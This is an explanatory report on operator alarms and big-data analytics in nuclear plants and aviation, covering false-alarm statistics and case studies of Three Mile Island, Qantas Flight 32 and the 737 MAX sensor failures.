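# Big-data analytics and operator alerts in nuclear plants and aviation

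## How alerts reach operators, and why most can be false

Nuclear power plants and aircraft have far more sensors than anyone can watch, measuring pressure, temperature, flow, vibration and electrical current. Software compares the readings with fixed limits or expected values, and calls a person's attention to a few of them with alarms. Plant staff usually say "alarm" and flight crews "alert". "Big-data analytics" is a loose name for the newer part of this software, which looks for patterns across many signals at once instead of comparing one signal with one limit, as older alarms do.

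The volume of data was a problem for nuclear operators even before big-data analytics. A typical control room has about 3,000 indicators and controls, according to *Humans with/as Big Data in Nuclear Energy* (Boring, Mortenson and colleagues, 2022), and digital technology makes it easy to add sensors that produce more data than operators can take in. The extra data can overload operators, but software that digests it for them can also remove context they need to make decisions.

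### One pressure reading, three layers

The pressurizer of a pressurized-water reactor is a vessel of water and steam that sets the pressure of the reactor's cooling water. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American plants, gives the numbers for one common design in its *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*. These plants normally hold the pressure at 2235 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), and four transmitters measure it. If the pressure falls, a controller turns up electric heaters that boil more of the water. If it rises, the controller sprays cooler water into the steam to condense some of it. In steady operation, operators don't need to be alerted to these adjustments.

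| Pressure (psig) | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2385 | Reactor trips (shuts down automatically) |
| 2335 | Relief valves open |
| 2260 to 2310 | Spray valves open progressively |
| 2235 | Normal setting |
| 2220 | Variable heaters run continuously |
| 2210 | Backup heaters switch on |
| 1865 | Reactor trips |
| 1807 | Safety injection starts |

The trips and safety injection belong to automatic protection, the layer that acts without the operator. If at least two of the four transmitters read above 2385 psig, the reactor shuts down, and the operator cannot block it. If pressure falls to 1807 psig, which may mean a leak, safety injection pumps emergency water into the cooling system. The NRC's *Draft Safety Evaluation by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a review of a sensor-monitoring method, states that US rules require designers to make such protection start automatically. During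 a planned cooldown, operators may block the low-pressure injection signal once the pressure is below 1915 psig, but the block lifts automatically when the pressure rises above that point again.

Alarms that require prompt human action form the next layer. A low-pressure alarm in the control room warns operators that the plant may have breached an operating limit. The limit is meant to prevent a film of steam from insulating the fuel from the water around it. When the reactor is cold, operators arm a separate overpressure system, which sounds an alarm at 400 psig. If they do nothing and the pressure keeps rising, one relief valve opens automatically at 425 psig and a second at 475 psig. Operators therefore have a margin of 25 psi to find and correct the cause before the first valve opens.

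The same kind of transmitter also feeds analytics software that advises engineers well before any trouble. In a method sold by the firm Analysis and Measurement Services (AMS), software takes the readings of a redundant group of transmitters from the plant computer, averages them and computes how far each one is from the average. If a transmitter strays beyond a preset limit, the software flags it to an analyst, and technicians check its calibration at a later outage. The NRC accepted the method in a final evaluation dated August 2021. AMS says Units 1 and 2 of Plant Vogtle were the first to use it. More elaborate systems replace the average with a learned model of normal behaviour.

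The layers differ most in how much time people have to think. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) places the main boundary around the "control loop", which includes every function that affects the plant's state in real time, including those performed by the human operators. Engineers outside the loop have more time to interpret results and face less regulation, which is partly why plants have adopted machine learning there first. Bye does not think the automatic safety layer is ready for AI, but he considers alarm filtering a possible use. He also cautions that a mistake in offline work such as maintenance can go unnoticed and later cause a failure that the operators must handle.

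### Who receives what

In a plant, the control-room operator receives alarms and is expected to act on them during the shift. The system engineer, who looks after a set of equipment over months and years, receives trends and early warnings. Some utilities have put a monitoring centre between the sensors and that engineer. Dominion Energy's *Monitoring and Diagnostic Center* describes one that went live for the Surry nuclear station in spring 2021. Its software takes in pressures, flows, levels, currents, voltages, vibration, and the temperatures of bearings and motor windings. Dominion's stated aims are to detect degradation early enough to plan repairs and to relieve system engineers of trending data by hand, but the slides give no record of faults caught or missed. Nuclear Engineering International describes a different tool, which several nuclear plants piloted in 2013. It alerts the user,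 lists possible causes, and then prompts the user for other information to choose between them.

In aviation, the pilot receives the alerts that matter during the flight. Aircraft also have automatic functions that move the controls without a pilot's command, and one of these was central to the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. Information about slow deterioration goes to the ground. *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022), advisory guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), covers how it is handled. The airline, the manufacturer or a third party may analyse the data, and the maintenance engineer acts on the result. The airline stays responsible for the programme even if it contracts the work out. Anyone who decides from the data alone whether a system is fit to fly needs the appropriate FAA certificate, and the monitoring system needs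 design approval for that use, which the FAA calls "certified for credit". If data are missing, technicians may have to do the ordinary manual task instead.

Few systems seem to have got that far. *Regulatory Aspects for Health Management in Aviation*, a presentation that draws on a 2023 airline-industry paper, describes current health management as additional monitoring alongside the normal maintenance programme, and says regulators still do not recognise certified credit. Rajamani, in *Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation*, also calls certification a barrier to wider use, though he is more hopeful about recent developments. So aircraft health alerts mostly add to the maintenance engineer's existing inspections rather than replacing them.

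### Hits, misses and the threshold

Each time a detector checks a piece of equipment, there are four possible outcomes. If a fault is present, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. If no fault is present, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection. A nuisance alarm, unlike a false alarm, reports its condition correctly, but the person who receives it has nothing to do about it.

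Healthy and faulty equipment give overlapping readings. A healthy pump sometimes runs warm, and a failing one can look normal for days. Moving the alarm threshold closer to normal readings therefore catches more faults but also causes more false alarms, and moving it further away does the reverse. Reducing both missed faults and false alarms requires better information, such as a less noisy sensor or a second measurement.

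Airlines make this choice with brakes. In the FAA's example, the manufacturer sets an alert at 2 percent of brake wear remaining, but the airline chooses to remove the brake at 5 percent to avoid a more expensive repair, so it replaces some brakes that still had life left. The FAA also asks operators that lack a formal surveillance system to report both kinds of error: faults that maintenance staff found but the monitoring should have detected, and detections that a workshop test could not confirm. Misses are harder to collect, because they are discovered only if someone is still checking in another way or the part breaks.

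### Why rare faults make most alarms false

The person who receives an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be true. That is its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true:

PPV = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the base rate, the share of checks at which a fault is present; d is the detection rate, the share of faults that set off an alarm; and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of fault-free checks that set one off. A false-alarm rate of 1% means that 1% of fault-free checks set off an alarm, not that 1% of alarms are false.

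Suppose a fault is present at one check in 10,000, the software detects 99% of faults, and the false-alarm rate is 1%. A million checks then include 100 with a fault and 999,900 without. The software catches 99 of the 100 faults and raises 9,999 false alarms, so about 1% of its 10,098 alarms are true. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% leaves about 1,000 false alarms and the same 99 true ones, which raises the share of true alarms to about 9%. Perfect detection would hardly help, because it would add only one true alarm. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, which is roughly the rate of the fault itself.

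The improvement from 1% to 9% assumed that detection stayed at 99%, which a higher threshold alone cannot deliver. Suppose instead that healthy readings follow a bell curve, that a fault raises them by four standard deviations (a standard deviation being the usual measure of scatter), and that the base rate is still one in 10,000:

| Alarm threshold (standard deviations above normal) | Faults caught | Healthy checks flagged | Share of alarms that are true |
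|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 84% | 0.13% | 6% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.003% | 61% |

An operator could believe the alarms in the bottom row, but would miss half the faults. Real sensor data tend to contain more extreme values than a bell curve predicts, so the true figures would probably be worse. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) pointed out more generally that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low positive predictive value, because dangerous conditions are so rare.

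In practice, most cargo-fire warnings on airliners are false. A presentation to the International Fire & Cabin Safety Research Conference (2016) counted about 800 detector events in cargo bays and four fires, or one fire for every 200 warnings. The underlying work covers US-registered aircraft from 2002 to 2011, and the FAA's *Research Into Fire, Smoke or Fumes Occurrences on Transport Airplanes* (2017) describes its own figures as approximations because many of the source records contain little detail. The ratio also depends on what counts as a true warning. One breakdown in the presentation attributes 18% of detector events to air systems and 2% to electrical systems, and at least some of those probably involved real smoke or fumes from something other than burning cargo. Still, an earlier study found the same ratio of 200 to 1. Cleary and Donnelly attribute a significant share of the false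 alarms to condensed water vapour and other airborne particles.

A designer can reasonably accept a great many false alarms from these detectors, because a missed fire can destroy the aircraft. The same presentation lists three cargo-bay fires, all of which did. But false alarms carry risks too. The FAA warned in 2000 that diversions can take crews to unfamiliar airports with shorter runways and weaker rescue services, and that a high ratio of false alarms can erode confidence and delay action in a real fire. Crews still face the problem. NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System's *B747 False Fire Warning Concerns* (2026) covers a captain's report from a Boeing 747-400 at 35,000 feet in November 2025.

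On the ground, the number of checks makes the problem worse. A monitoring system that checks 500 signals every hour makes 12,000 checks a day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it produces an average of 12 false alarms a day, and if an engineer needs half an hour for each, clearing them takes six hours. If real faults occur once a month, the engineer will go through about 360 false alarms for each true one. The count can be higher on some days, because a single badly calibrated sensor can produce a false alarm at every hourly check until someone deals with it.

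The reactor trip uses redundancy to reduce false alarms. Suppose each of four transmitters has a 99% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, and the system acts only when at least two agree. If the transmitters err independently, the combined false-alarm rate drops to about 0.0006% and detection rises above 99.99%. If one check in 10,000 involves a real fault, about 94% of the resulting signals are true, compared with 9% for a single transmitter. These rates are illustrative, not measured at any plant, and the improvement depends on the errors being independent.

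### The person at the end of the line

Getty and colleagues observed that operators often respond slowly, or not at all, to warnings that are usually false, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* cites earlier work by Sorkin and Woods in which an automated aid improved a person's performance only when the aid's false-alarm rate was fairly low.

Operators can also err by trusting a detector too much when it is silent. In the first example above, the detector gave no alert nearly 990,000 times and missed one fault. Anyone who works with such a system will learn to trust its silence, and will nearly always be right. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, so that its failures go unnoticed. The definition is hard to apply because someone has to decide how much checking is warranted. The risk of losing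 an aircraft justifies much more checking than the risk of losing a spare part, even if the detector is equally reliable in both cases.

Automation bias is an error in decision-making in which a person follows an automated recommendation, or fails to act without one, despite contrary evidence. An engineer who never looks at the raw trends because the software has flagged nothing may be complacent, while one who sees in them that a bearing is heating up, but leaves it alone because there was no alert, shows automation bias. Experiments have measured both, and the results vary considerably by task.

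Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what the plant or aircraft is doing, what that means and where it is heading. Operators can lose it without making any wrong decision about an alarm. Boring and colleagues compare an operator who searches the indicators for information to a wolf, and one who waits for alarms to a spider. Automated analytics can push operators towards waiting, even though searching was part of how they kept track of the plant. Bye asks whether the human oversight that rules now require for AI is possible without human insight.

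Much therefore depends on whether the person has evidence that does not come from the alerting software or its sensors. A second screen fed by the same transmitter adds no independent evidence. Flight crews have little to check a cargo-fire warning against because, as FlightGlobal reported, they cannot verify fire-sensor readings from remote compartments. An analyst who sees four pressure transmitters agree has somewhat better evidence. But the NRC staff worried that all the transmitters in a group might drift the same way, shifting the average with them, so that the software would flag nothing. The method therefore limits how long a group may run before technicians calibrate at least one of its transmitters directly. For each case below, from Three Mile Island onward, this report considers what the person still checks independently.

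## Three Mile Island: too many alarms at once

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor lost cooling water through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes before operators closed a backup valve. For most of that time the operators had enough evidence in the control room to identify the leak, but they also had more than 100 alarms. People often cite the accident as a case of alarm overload, and the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, criticised the alarm system. It also found that instruments had misled the operators and that training had left them unprepared. The commission estimated that the metal cladding had failed on around 90 percent of the fuel rods, although almost all the radioactive iodine that escaped from the fuel stayed inside the plant.

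### From the pump trip to the closed valve

The unit was running at 97 percent power when the pumps that fed water to its steam generators began to stop at 36 seconds after 4 a.m. A steam generator uses heat from the reactor's water to boil a separate supply of water, which produces steam for the turbine and cools the reactor. Without that supply, the reactor's water heated up and expanded. The pressure reached 2,255 psi, 100 psi above normal, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor shut down automatically.

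Five seconds after the shutdown, the pressure had fallen to 2,205 psi and the relief valve should have closed. It stuck open, but its light on the control panel went out. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve. The operators assumed the valve had shut.

The water level in the pressurizer also misled the operators. Normally only the pressurizer contains steam and the rest of the cooling system is full of liquid water, so the pressurizer level is a fair guide to how much water the whole system holds. No instrument measured the level in the reactor vessel. Forty-eight seconds into the accident, the pressurizer level began to rise while the pressure was still falling, at first because pumps were adding water faster than the valve released it. After about five and a half minutes, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed liquid water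 up into the pressurizer, so the level there kept rising while the total amount of water in the system fell.

Two emergency high-pressure injection pumps had started automatically about two minutes into the accident and were adding roughly 1,000 gallons of water a minute. About two and a half minutes later, Edward Frederick, one of the two control-room operators, shut one down and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He later testified that the rising water level had made him think too much water was being injected and the system was close to "going solid", or filling completely with water. Instructors had taught operators to avoid that condition because pressure is hard to control without a cushion of steam.

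Other evidence of a leak followed:

| Time | What the crew could observe | How they took it |
|---|---|---|
| 4:11 a.m. | Alarm for high water in the sump of the containment building | Water of unknown origin; they later stopped the sump pumps |
| 4:20 a.m. | Neutron count above normal, because of steam in the core | They did not recognise the cause |
| First two hours | High temperature in the drain pipe below the relief valve | Heat left over from the valve's brief opening |
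| Shortly after 5 a.m. | Severe vibration in the main coolant pumps, which were pumping steam as well as water | A danger to the pumps; they shut down all four by 5:41 |

The drain-pipe temperature should have been the most useful of these readings. Under one emergency procedure, 200°F was a sign of an open relief valve, and under another, operators were to close the backup valve, called the block valve, at 130°F. But the relief valve or one near it had been leaking slightly before the accident. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered earlier readings of just over 200°F, so he dismissed a temperature that he recalled as about 230°F. Recorded data show that it reached 285°F.

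### Alarms, instruments and training

The flood of alarms, the misleading instruments and the poor training at Three Mile Island had different causes and needed different fixes, though accounts of the accident tend not to distinguish them.

The alarm count reached 100 within minutes. Craig Faust, the other control-room operator, testified that he "would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel" because it gave the crew no useful information. The President's Commission found that the plant's engineering firm, Burns and Roe, had recognised during design the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it. One of the unit's operators had complained about the control room after an incident in April 1978, but the utility took no corrective action.

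The operators also could not rely on the printed record to work out the order of events. The printer that logged alarms ran as much as 161 minutes behind and at one point jammed, losing part of the record. If it was up to date at 4 a.m., it could not have fallen that far behind before 6:41. The operators had closed the block valve by then, so the longest delay would not have prolonged the leak. But even a shorter delay would have made the printout a poor guide in the first half hour. A separate recorder, which the reactor's supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, had installed for the plant's start-up and never removed, kept a large amount of data that later helped investigators.

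Even without the alarms, the valve light and the pressurizer level would have misled the crew. According to the NRC, the instruments indicated that the valve was closed, and staff did not know that cooling water was pouring out as steam. Several other instruments went off-scale during the accident because they were not designed to measure accident conditions. Some important indicators were on the back of the control panel. A yellow maintenance tag hid one of two lights showing that valves in the emergency feedwater lines were closed, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other.

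Training gave the operators a reason to believe the wrong reading because it stressed the pressurizer level and the danger of letting the pressurizer fill completely with water ("going solid"). The emergency procedure for a stuck-open relief valve did not state that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed the block valve. In its licensing reviews, the NRC had concentrated on large pipe ruptures, in which pressure and water level fall together, and had paid little attention to small leaks.

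An incident at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, had given warning of the accident in September 1977. A relief valve stuck open, and the water level in the pressurizer rose as the pressure fell. The operators there also interfered with the injection pumps, apparently because they trusted the level. No serious harm followed, because they closed the block valve after about 20 minutes and the reactor was at only 9 percent power. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memo that if the same event happened at full power, it was quite possible, "perhaps probable", that the core would be uncovered. An engineer at another utility and an NRC official raised related concerns, but nobody told the other plants how operators should respond before the Three Mile Island accident happened.

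### How much the alarms explain

The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the relief valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut back the injection pumps. Frederick's decision is therefore the best test of the overload explanation. He made it less than five minutes into the accident, while alarms were still arriving. But he was watching the level and acted on it as his training encouraged, and his testimony does not describe missing the vital alarm among the others.

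A different crew in a different control room made the same mistake at Davis-Besse, which supports the same conclusion. The comparison is imperfect, because that crew may also have faced too many alarms at once.

The sump alarm is a stronger test of whether overload was the main problem, because it was accurate, pointed to a leak, and arrived among many others. Frederick still learned about the water. Somebody in the auxiliary building telephoned him at about 4:20 to report more than six feet of it in the sump, and the control-room computer gave him the same figure. He then recommended turning off the sump pumps to avoid sending possibly radioactive water outside the containment building. This was a sensible precaution, but he did not conclude that the water was coming from the reactor. A more prominent alarm might have alerted him some minutes sooner, but I doubt it would have changed his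 diagnosis.

People who arrived after the initial flood of alarms did not do much better at first. George Kunder, the superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45. He testified that he had never seen a high pressurizer level together with low pressure, and he did not work out the cause either. Accounts differ on who got the block valve closed at 6:22. Leland Rogers, the Babcock & Wilcox representative, recalled asking about it on a conference call. Frederick credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, but also testified that the crew could think of nothing else to try. A newcomer may well have helped, but only after two hours.

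The overload had some effect. It took eight minutes for anyone to discover that closed valves were keeping emergency feedwater from the steam generators. The NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident, listed this first among six potential failures behind the core damage, though the list was preliminary. The President's Commission, which had more time to investigate, described the eight-minute delay as a distraction that did not significantly affect the outcome. The alarms probably contributed in much the same way, by distracting the crew and leaving the panel of little use to them. Even without so many alarms, a crew with the same valve light, level reading and training could still have lost the core.

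The drain-pipe temperature, the sump level and the rising pressure in the containment building also gave the operators evidence that did not depend on the valve light or the pressurizer level. But the operators did not understand the plant well enough to trust these readings over the other two.

### What plants changed

After the accident, the NRC required its licensees to review their control rooms, including the alarm panels, and correct design deficiencies. In *Task I.D*, the control-room design part of its action plan, the NRC also called for a safety-parameter display, which gathers the few readings that describe the plant's overall condition: control of the nuclear reaction, core cooling, the integrity of the cooling system, radioactivity and containment conditions. At Three Mile Island, seeing pressure and coolant temperature together would have helped, because falling pressure and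 a steady temperature during injection meant that the reactor was leaking. Plants installed the display at different times, and the designs varied. In 1989 the NRC was still publishing examples of designs that its staff had found acceptable and unacceptable.

The NRC also required a direct indication of relief-valve position, and plants rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms such as lost cooling before diagnosing the cause. Neither change reduces the number of alarms, but each would probably have helped Frederick more than having fewer alarms.

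For the alarms themselves, designers looked to other industries. Canchak (1982), in *Alarms Within Advanced Display Systems*, surveyed five advanced alarm-handling systems from industries with problems similar to those of nuclear plants. The conventional methods, which plants still use, are easiest to judge by applying them to this accident:

- **Prioritisation** gives each alarm a rank, usually by the severity of the consequence and the time available to respond. A fixed rank can be wrong for the occasion. High water in a sump is often a housekeeping matter, but here it was among the best clues to the leak.
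- **Grouping** places related alarms together or combines them into one. A single "feedwater system" alarm is easier to take in than a dozen separate ones, but the operator has to open the group to find out that a valve is closed.
- **First-out alarms** mark whichever alarm in a group came first, since later ones are often its consequences. At Three Mile Island this would have directed attention to the feedwater pumps or the turbine. That was where the upset began, but the failure that mattered came 13 seconds later.
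- **Suppression by plant state** hides alarms that are normal in the current condition, such as low steam flow to a turbine that has already shut down. Flight decks similarly hold back some alerts during take-off. The risk is that the plant is not really in the state that the rule assumes.

NUREG-0700 (Revision 3, 2020) guides NRC staff in reviewing control-room designs but does not itself impose requirements. It distinguishes filtering, which removes an alarm so that operators cannot retrieve it, from suppression, which takes an alarm off the main display but keeps it available on request. The difference matters if the designer has misjudged which alarms are unimportant.

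### Alarm rates, and why floods persist

Industry now has numerical benchmarks for alarm overload. ISA-18.2, an American standard for alarm systems in the process industries, and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, treat an average of about one alarm per operator every 10 minutes as very likely acceptable, and about two every 10 minutes as the most an operator can manage. They describe an alarm flood as a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them, for example more than 10 in 10 minutes, and recommend that a plant spend less than about 1 percent of its time in a flood.

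EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of industrial equipment users, rates fewer than 10 alarms in the first 10 minutes after a major upset as manageable, 20 to 100 as hard to cope with, and more than 100 as so excessive that operators are likely to abandon the alarm system. Faust's wish to throw the panel away is consistent with that last category.

An average alarm rate can hide a flood, so the standards measure floods separately. A plant with 100 alarms in 10 minutes and 44 over the rest of the day still meets the benchmark of one every 10 minutes. Even good scores on both measures would not show whether the alarms were informative, since Three Mile Island could have met all of these targets with the same defective valve light.

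Alarm floods are hard to eliminate because most of the alarms in them are true. When the feedwater pumps stop, flows, temperatures, pressures and levels all over the plant leave their normal ranges within seconds. Methods that reduce false alarms, such as requiring two sensors to agree, don't help because the sensors agree. The designer has to decide in advance which true alarms the operator can do without, and the answer depends on what else has gone wrong.

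An alarm-suppression rule written for an ordinary loss of feedwater would not have suited Three Mile Island, where closed valves had also cut off the emergency supply and the relief valve had stuck open. Ten pieces of equipment that can each work or fail have 1,024 possible combinations, and 20 have more than a million. Designers can write and test rules for only a small share of these, which is part of the appeal of learning from data which alarms to suppress, as researchers at the Halden project in Norway have tried to do. But some of the difficulty would remain with any method. Pressure falls after a normal shutdown and after one with a leak, so the same low-pressure alarm may be correct in both cases during the first few seconds. A filter that hides the alarm after a normal shutdown therefore needs some other way to recognise a leak.

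## Qantas Flight 32 and the Boeing 737 MAX: pilots facing many alerts

Airliners already rank, group and suppress alerts by rules that engineers wrote in advance. Even with these rules, an engine burst on a Qantas Airbus A380 set off dozens of alerts in November 2010. The crew landed safely. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor on each of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft set off several alerts while an automatic function pushed the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. The software on both types of aircraft followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning.

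### How a flight deck ranks its alerts

The US standard for crew alerts on large airliners is section 25.1322 of the FAA's airworthiness rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a closely matching rule with the same number. Both sort alerts by how soon the crew must know about a condition and how soon they must act:

| Alert | Crew must know | Crew must act | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
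| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Afterwards | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Yes, but less urgently | Possibly, later | Any except red or green |

The rule requires warnings and cautions to reach the pilots through at least two senses, usually sight and hearing, and requires the designer to limit the effects of false and nuisance alerts. Pilots must also be able to readily detect and understand alerts in all foreseeable conditions, "including conditions where multiple alerts are provided".

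Airbus aircraft use a function called Electronic Centralised Aircraft Monitoring (ECAM). *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report on the Qantas accident, explains how the A380's version works. A level 3 alert is red, comes with a sound and requires an immediate response. A level 2 alert is amber and has a different sound, while a level 1 alert is amber and silent. Level 1 roughly matches the rule's advisory, although Airbus uses "advisory" for an earlier stage, in which a reading has begun to drift but nothing has failed.

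Each alert brings up its own checklist on a central screen, and often a diagram of the affected system on the screen below. The pilot who is not flying reads each step aloud, carries it out and marks it complete. Before using some switches, both pilots must agree that they have the right one. If several alerts arrive together, ECAM puts the most important procedure first, and the crew are supposed to finish it before starting the next, unless a more important alert interrupts them. Less important alerts may be out of sight at the end of the queue. Once the crew have cleared the queue, a Status page lists the systems that no longer work, the resulting limits on the flight and any procedures left for the approach.

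ECAM also divides a flight into 12 phases, from switching on the electrical power to five minutes after the last engine stops. It holds back many alerts during take-off and the initial climb so that they don't distract the pilots. This carries the same risk as suppressing alarms in a control room according to the plant's state.

### An engine failure that disabled much of an A380

Qantas Flight 32 left Singapore for Sydney on 4 November 2010 with 469 people on board. About four minutes later, at 7,000 feet, the pilots heard two bangs. Oil from a cracked pipe had caught fire inside engine 2, the inner engine on the left wing. The heat separated a turbine disc from its shaft, and the disc sped up until it burst. Fragments went through the wing and the underside of the fuselage, cutting about 650 wires.

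One burst engine disabled so many systems because the fragments also cut backup wiring. One main bundle of wires ran along the front edge of the left wing, and another ran through the belly of the aircraft and carried backup wiring for some of the same systems. The safety analysis that regulators accepted had considered different kinds of fragment in separate scenarios, but on this flight several fragments on different paths damaged both bundles.

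The aircraft lost:

- one of its two hydraulic systems, and some of the backup in the other;
- the electrical generators on engines 1 and 2;
- the slats on the front of the wings, which help it to fly slowly, and some use of the ailerons and spoilers that control roll;
- automatic control of engine thrust;
- much of its braking, and the normal means of lowering the landing gear;
- the ability to dump fuel, and much of the ability to move it between tanks.

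The autopilot still worked, so the captain could keep the aircraft level in a holding pattern while the others dealt with the messages.

### Counting and clearing the messages

Published counts of the messages on Flight 32 differ. David Evans, a senior captain on the flight deck, said in an interview in Australian Flying's *Inside the Qantas A380 engine emergency* that there were 43 in the first minute and probably ten more afterwards. The Airplane Geeks Podcast's *QF32 A380 Uncontained Engine Failure* refers to a hundred checklists completed in the air, but that isn't a count of messages, because one message can return several times and some checklists come from other sources. The ATSB writes of a "multitude" of messages and concentrates on reconstructing their order.

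A reliable total would be hard to produce because it depends on whether repeated messages count. Nearly all the messages cleared 22 seconds after the first one appeared, then came back about 27 seconds after that. Some fuel procedures that the crew had already completed also returned, because one of the steps reset the fuel-measuring computer. Even 43 messages in a minute is far more than is considered manageable under plant benchmarks, although ECAM presented the procedures one at a time.

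Investigators did not have a voice recording of this part of the flight, because the recorder kept only the last two hours and an engine went on running long after landing. They reconstructed the sequence from aircraft data and the pilots' memories:

| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:01 | First message: engine 2 turbine overheat |
| 10:02 | Crew report an urgent situation to air traffic control |
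| 10:10 to 10:12 | Crew question a hydraulic message and check other displays |
| 10:18 | Aircraft enters the holding pattern |
| 10:23 to 10:31 | Crew study the fuel system, with its page on display for eight minutes |
| 10:37 | Crew clear the list of messages and begin to review the Status page |
| 10:45 | Crew start the auxiliary power unit to try to restore electrical power |
| 11:13 | Crew turn to preparations for landing |
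| 11:46 | Aircraft lands |

The ATSB says the crew took about 50 minutes to complete all of the initial procedures. Its timeline shows the crew clearing the list in 36 minutes, so the longer figure probably includes the review that followed. Evans remembered the work taking nearly two hours, which is about how long the aircraft stayed in the air after the engine burst.

### Five pilots, and the instructions they questioned

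Qantas Flight 32 had five pilots, though an A380 needs only two. Richard de Crespigny was the captain, Matt Hicks was the first officer, and Mark Johnson was the second officer, there to relieve the others. According to Flight Safety Australia's *QF32 and the black swan* (2016), Harry Wubben was giving de Crespigny a routine check, and Evans was supervising Wubben.

De Crespigny flew the aircraft and Hicks worked through ECAM, as a two-pilot crew normally would. Johnson went to the cabin to inspect the damage from there. The two check captains discussed the procedures with the operating crew, and Evans made the first announcement to the passengers. The additional pilots also worked on the landing calculation.

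The crew had to correct for the software from the first procedure onward. That procedure was to pull engine 2 back to idle and watch it for 30 seconds. A fire warning then appeared for a second or two, and when the overheat message returned, its 30-second countdown restarted. Hicks had started a stopwatch, according to Evans, so the crew knew the 30 seconds had already passed and shut the engine down.

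At about 10:10 the pilots noticed a message in the queue about the yellow hydraulic system. Engines 3 and 4, on the undamaged right wing, drive its pumps, so the pilots wondered whether ECAM was faulty. They opened the engine and hydraulic pages, discussed what they saw and decided that it probably wasn't. The pages could not fully settle the question because they too relied on the aircraft's damaged wiring. Airbus later concluded that every message had reflected a real condition of the aircraft.

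They made the opposite decision about the fuel and chose not to move it between tanks. ECAM displayed procedures for doing so as the two sides became unbalanced, but the pilots did not know whether the pipes were intact. By then they also had evidence of a leak from outside the alerting system. A passenger who was also a Qantas pilot had shown Johnson the leak on the tail camera picture, and Johnson had then seen a trail about half a metre wide behind the wing. Evans put the uncorrected imbalance at nearly ten tonnes, but in later simulator tests the aircraft remained controllable at every imbalance the investigators tried.

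Some instructions were impossible to follow. Evans recalled a message that the centre of gravity was out of limits, which called for moving fuel forward from the tail, and then another that transfer from the tail was unavailable. Both may have been true, but ECAM could not combine them into an action the crew could take.

The pilots also missed a useful signal among the alerts. The cabin crew had seen the damage and tried to call the flight deck on an emergency channel. Rosenkrans (2013) recounts in *Presence of Mind* that the call sounded a horn, which the pilots silenced without recognising what it was. Johnson's inspection followed a later call that got through, so the confusion may have delayed the pilots' best independent evidence.

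Another program nearly misled the crew about landing. The extra pilots entered nine failed systems and the aircraft's maximum landing weight, although the aircraft was 41 tonnes heavier. At that weight, the program added a separate safety margin for each failure and could not find a solution within the runway's 4,000 metres. When the pilots entered the real weight, it added the margin only once and predicted that the aircraft would stop with 100 metres to spare. Evans instead remembered that they had solved the problem by removing minor failures from the list. In both accounts, the crew did not treat the first result as final. The ATSB warned that such a result could lead another crew to delay landing or divert.

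On the ground, engine 1 would not shut down, and firefighters took about three hours to stop it with foam. ECAM does not enter its last flight phase until the final engine has stopped, so the software kept withholding messages that the pilots would normally have seen. The evidence does not suggest that the missing messages did any harm, but the designers of the suppression rule had not expected this situation.

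The ATSB thought two pilots would probably have responded in much the same way, perhaps by staying in the air longer or dropping less important tasks. Evans hoped so too, and de Crespigny told Flight Safety Australia that any Qantas crew would have done as well. Nobody can test this properly. Evans said attempts to recreate the event in a simulator had failed, and the crew had about 34,600 flying hours between them, not counting the two check captains.

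De Crespigny later visited Airbus several times to discuss changes. *Technical Lessons from QF32* (2015), on his website QF32.aero, includes a proposal for a "LAND ASAP" button on the ECAM control panel. ECAM already displays those words in its most serious procedures. A button would presumably let the crew set aside the full list when they do not have an hour to spend in a holding pattern.

### How one sensor misled the 737 MAX crews

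The 737 MAX crews had fewer alerts than the Qantas crew, but they also had less time, and their aircraft was harder to control. The faulty sensor measured angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. A 737 has one of these sensors on each side of its nose.

Boeing had fitted the MAX with larger engines, which tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. To counter this, it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and a high angle-of-attack reading from a single sensor was enough to trigger it. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed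 high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches.

On both accident flights the captain's side read too high, by about 20 degrees on Lion Air Flight 610 and 59 degrees on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The same reading produced several effects:

| Effect | Meaning | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Shaking control column | The aircraft is close to a stall | No |
| Airspeed and altitude "disagree" alerts | The captain's and first officer's instruments differ | Yes, but the alerts did not identify the sensor |
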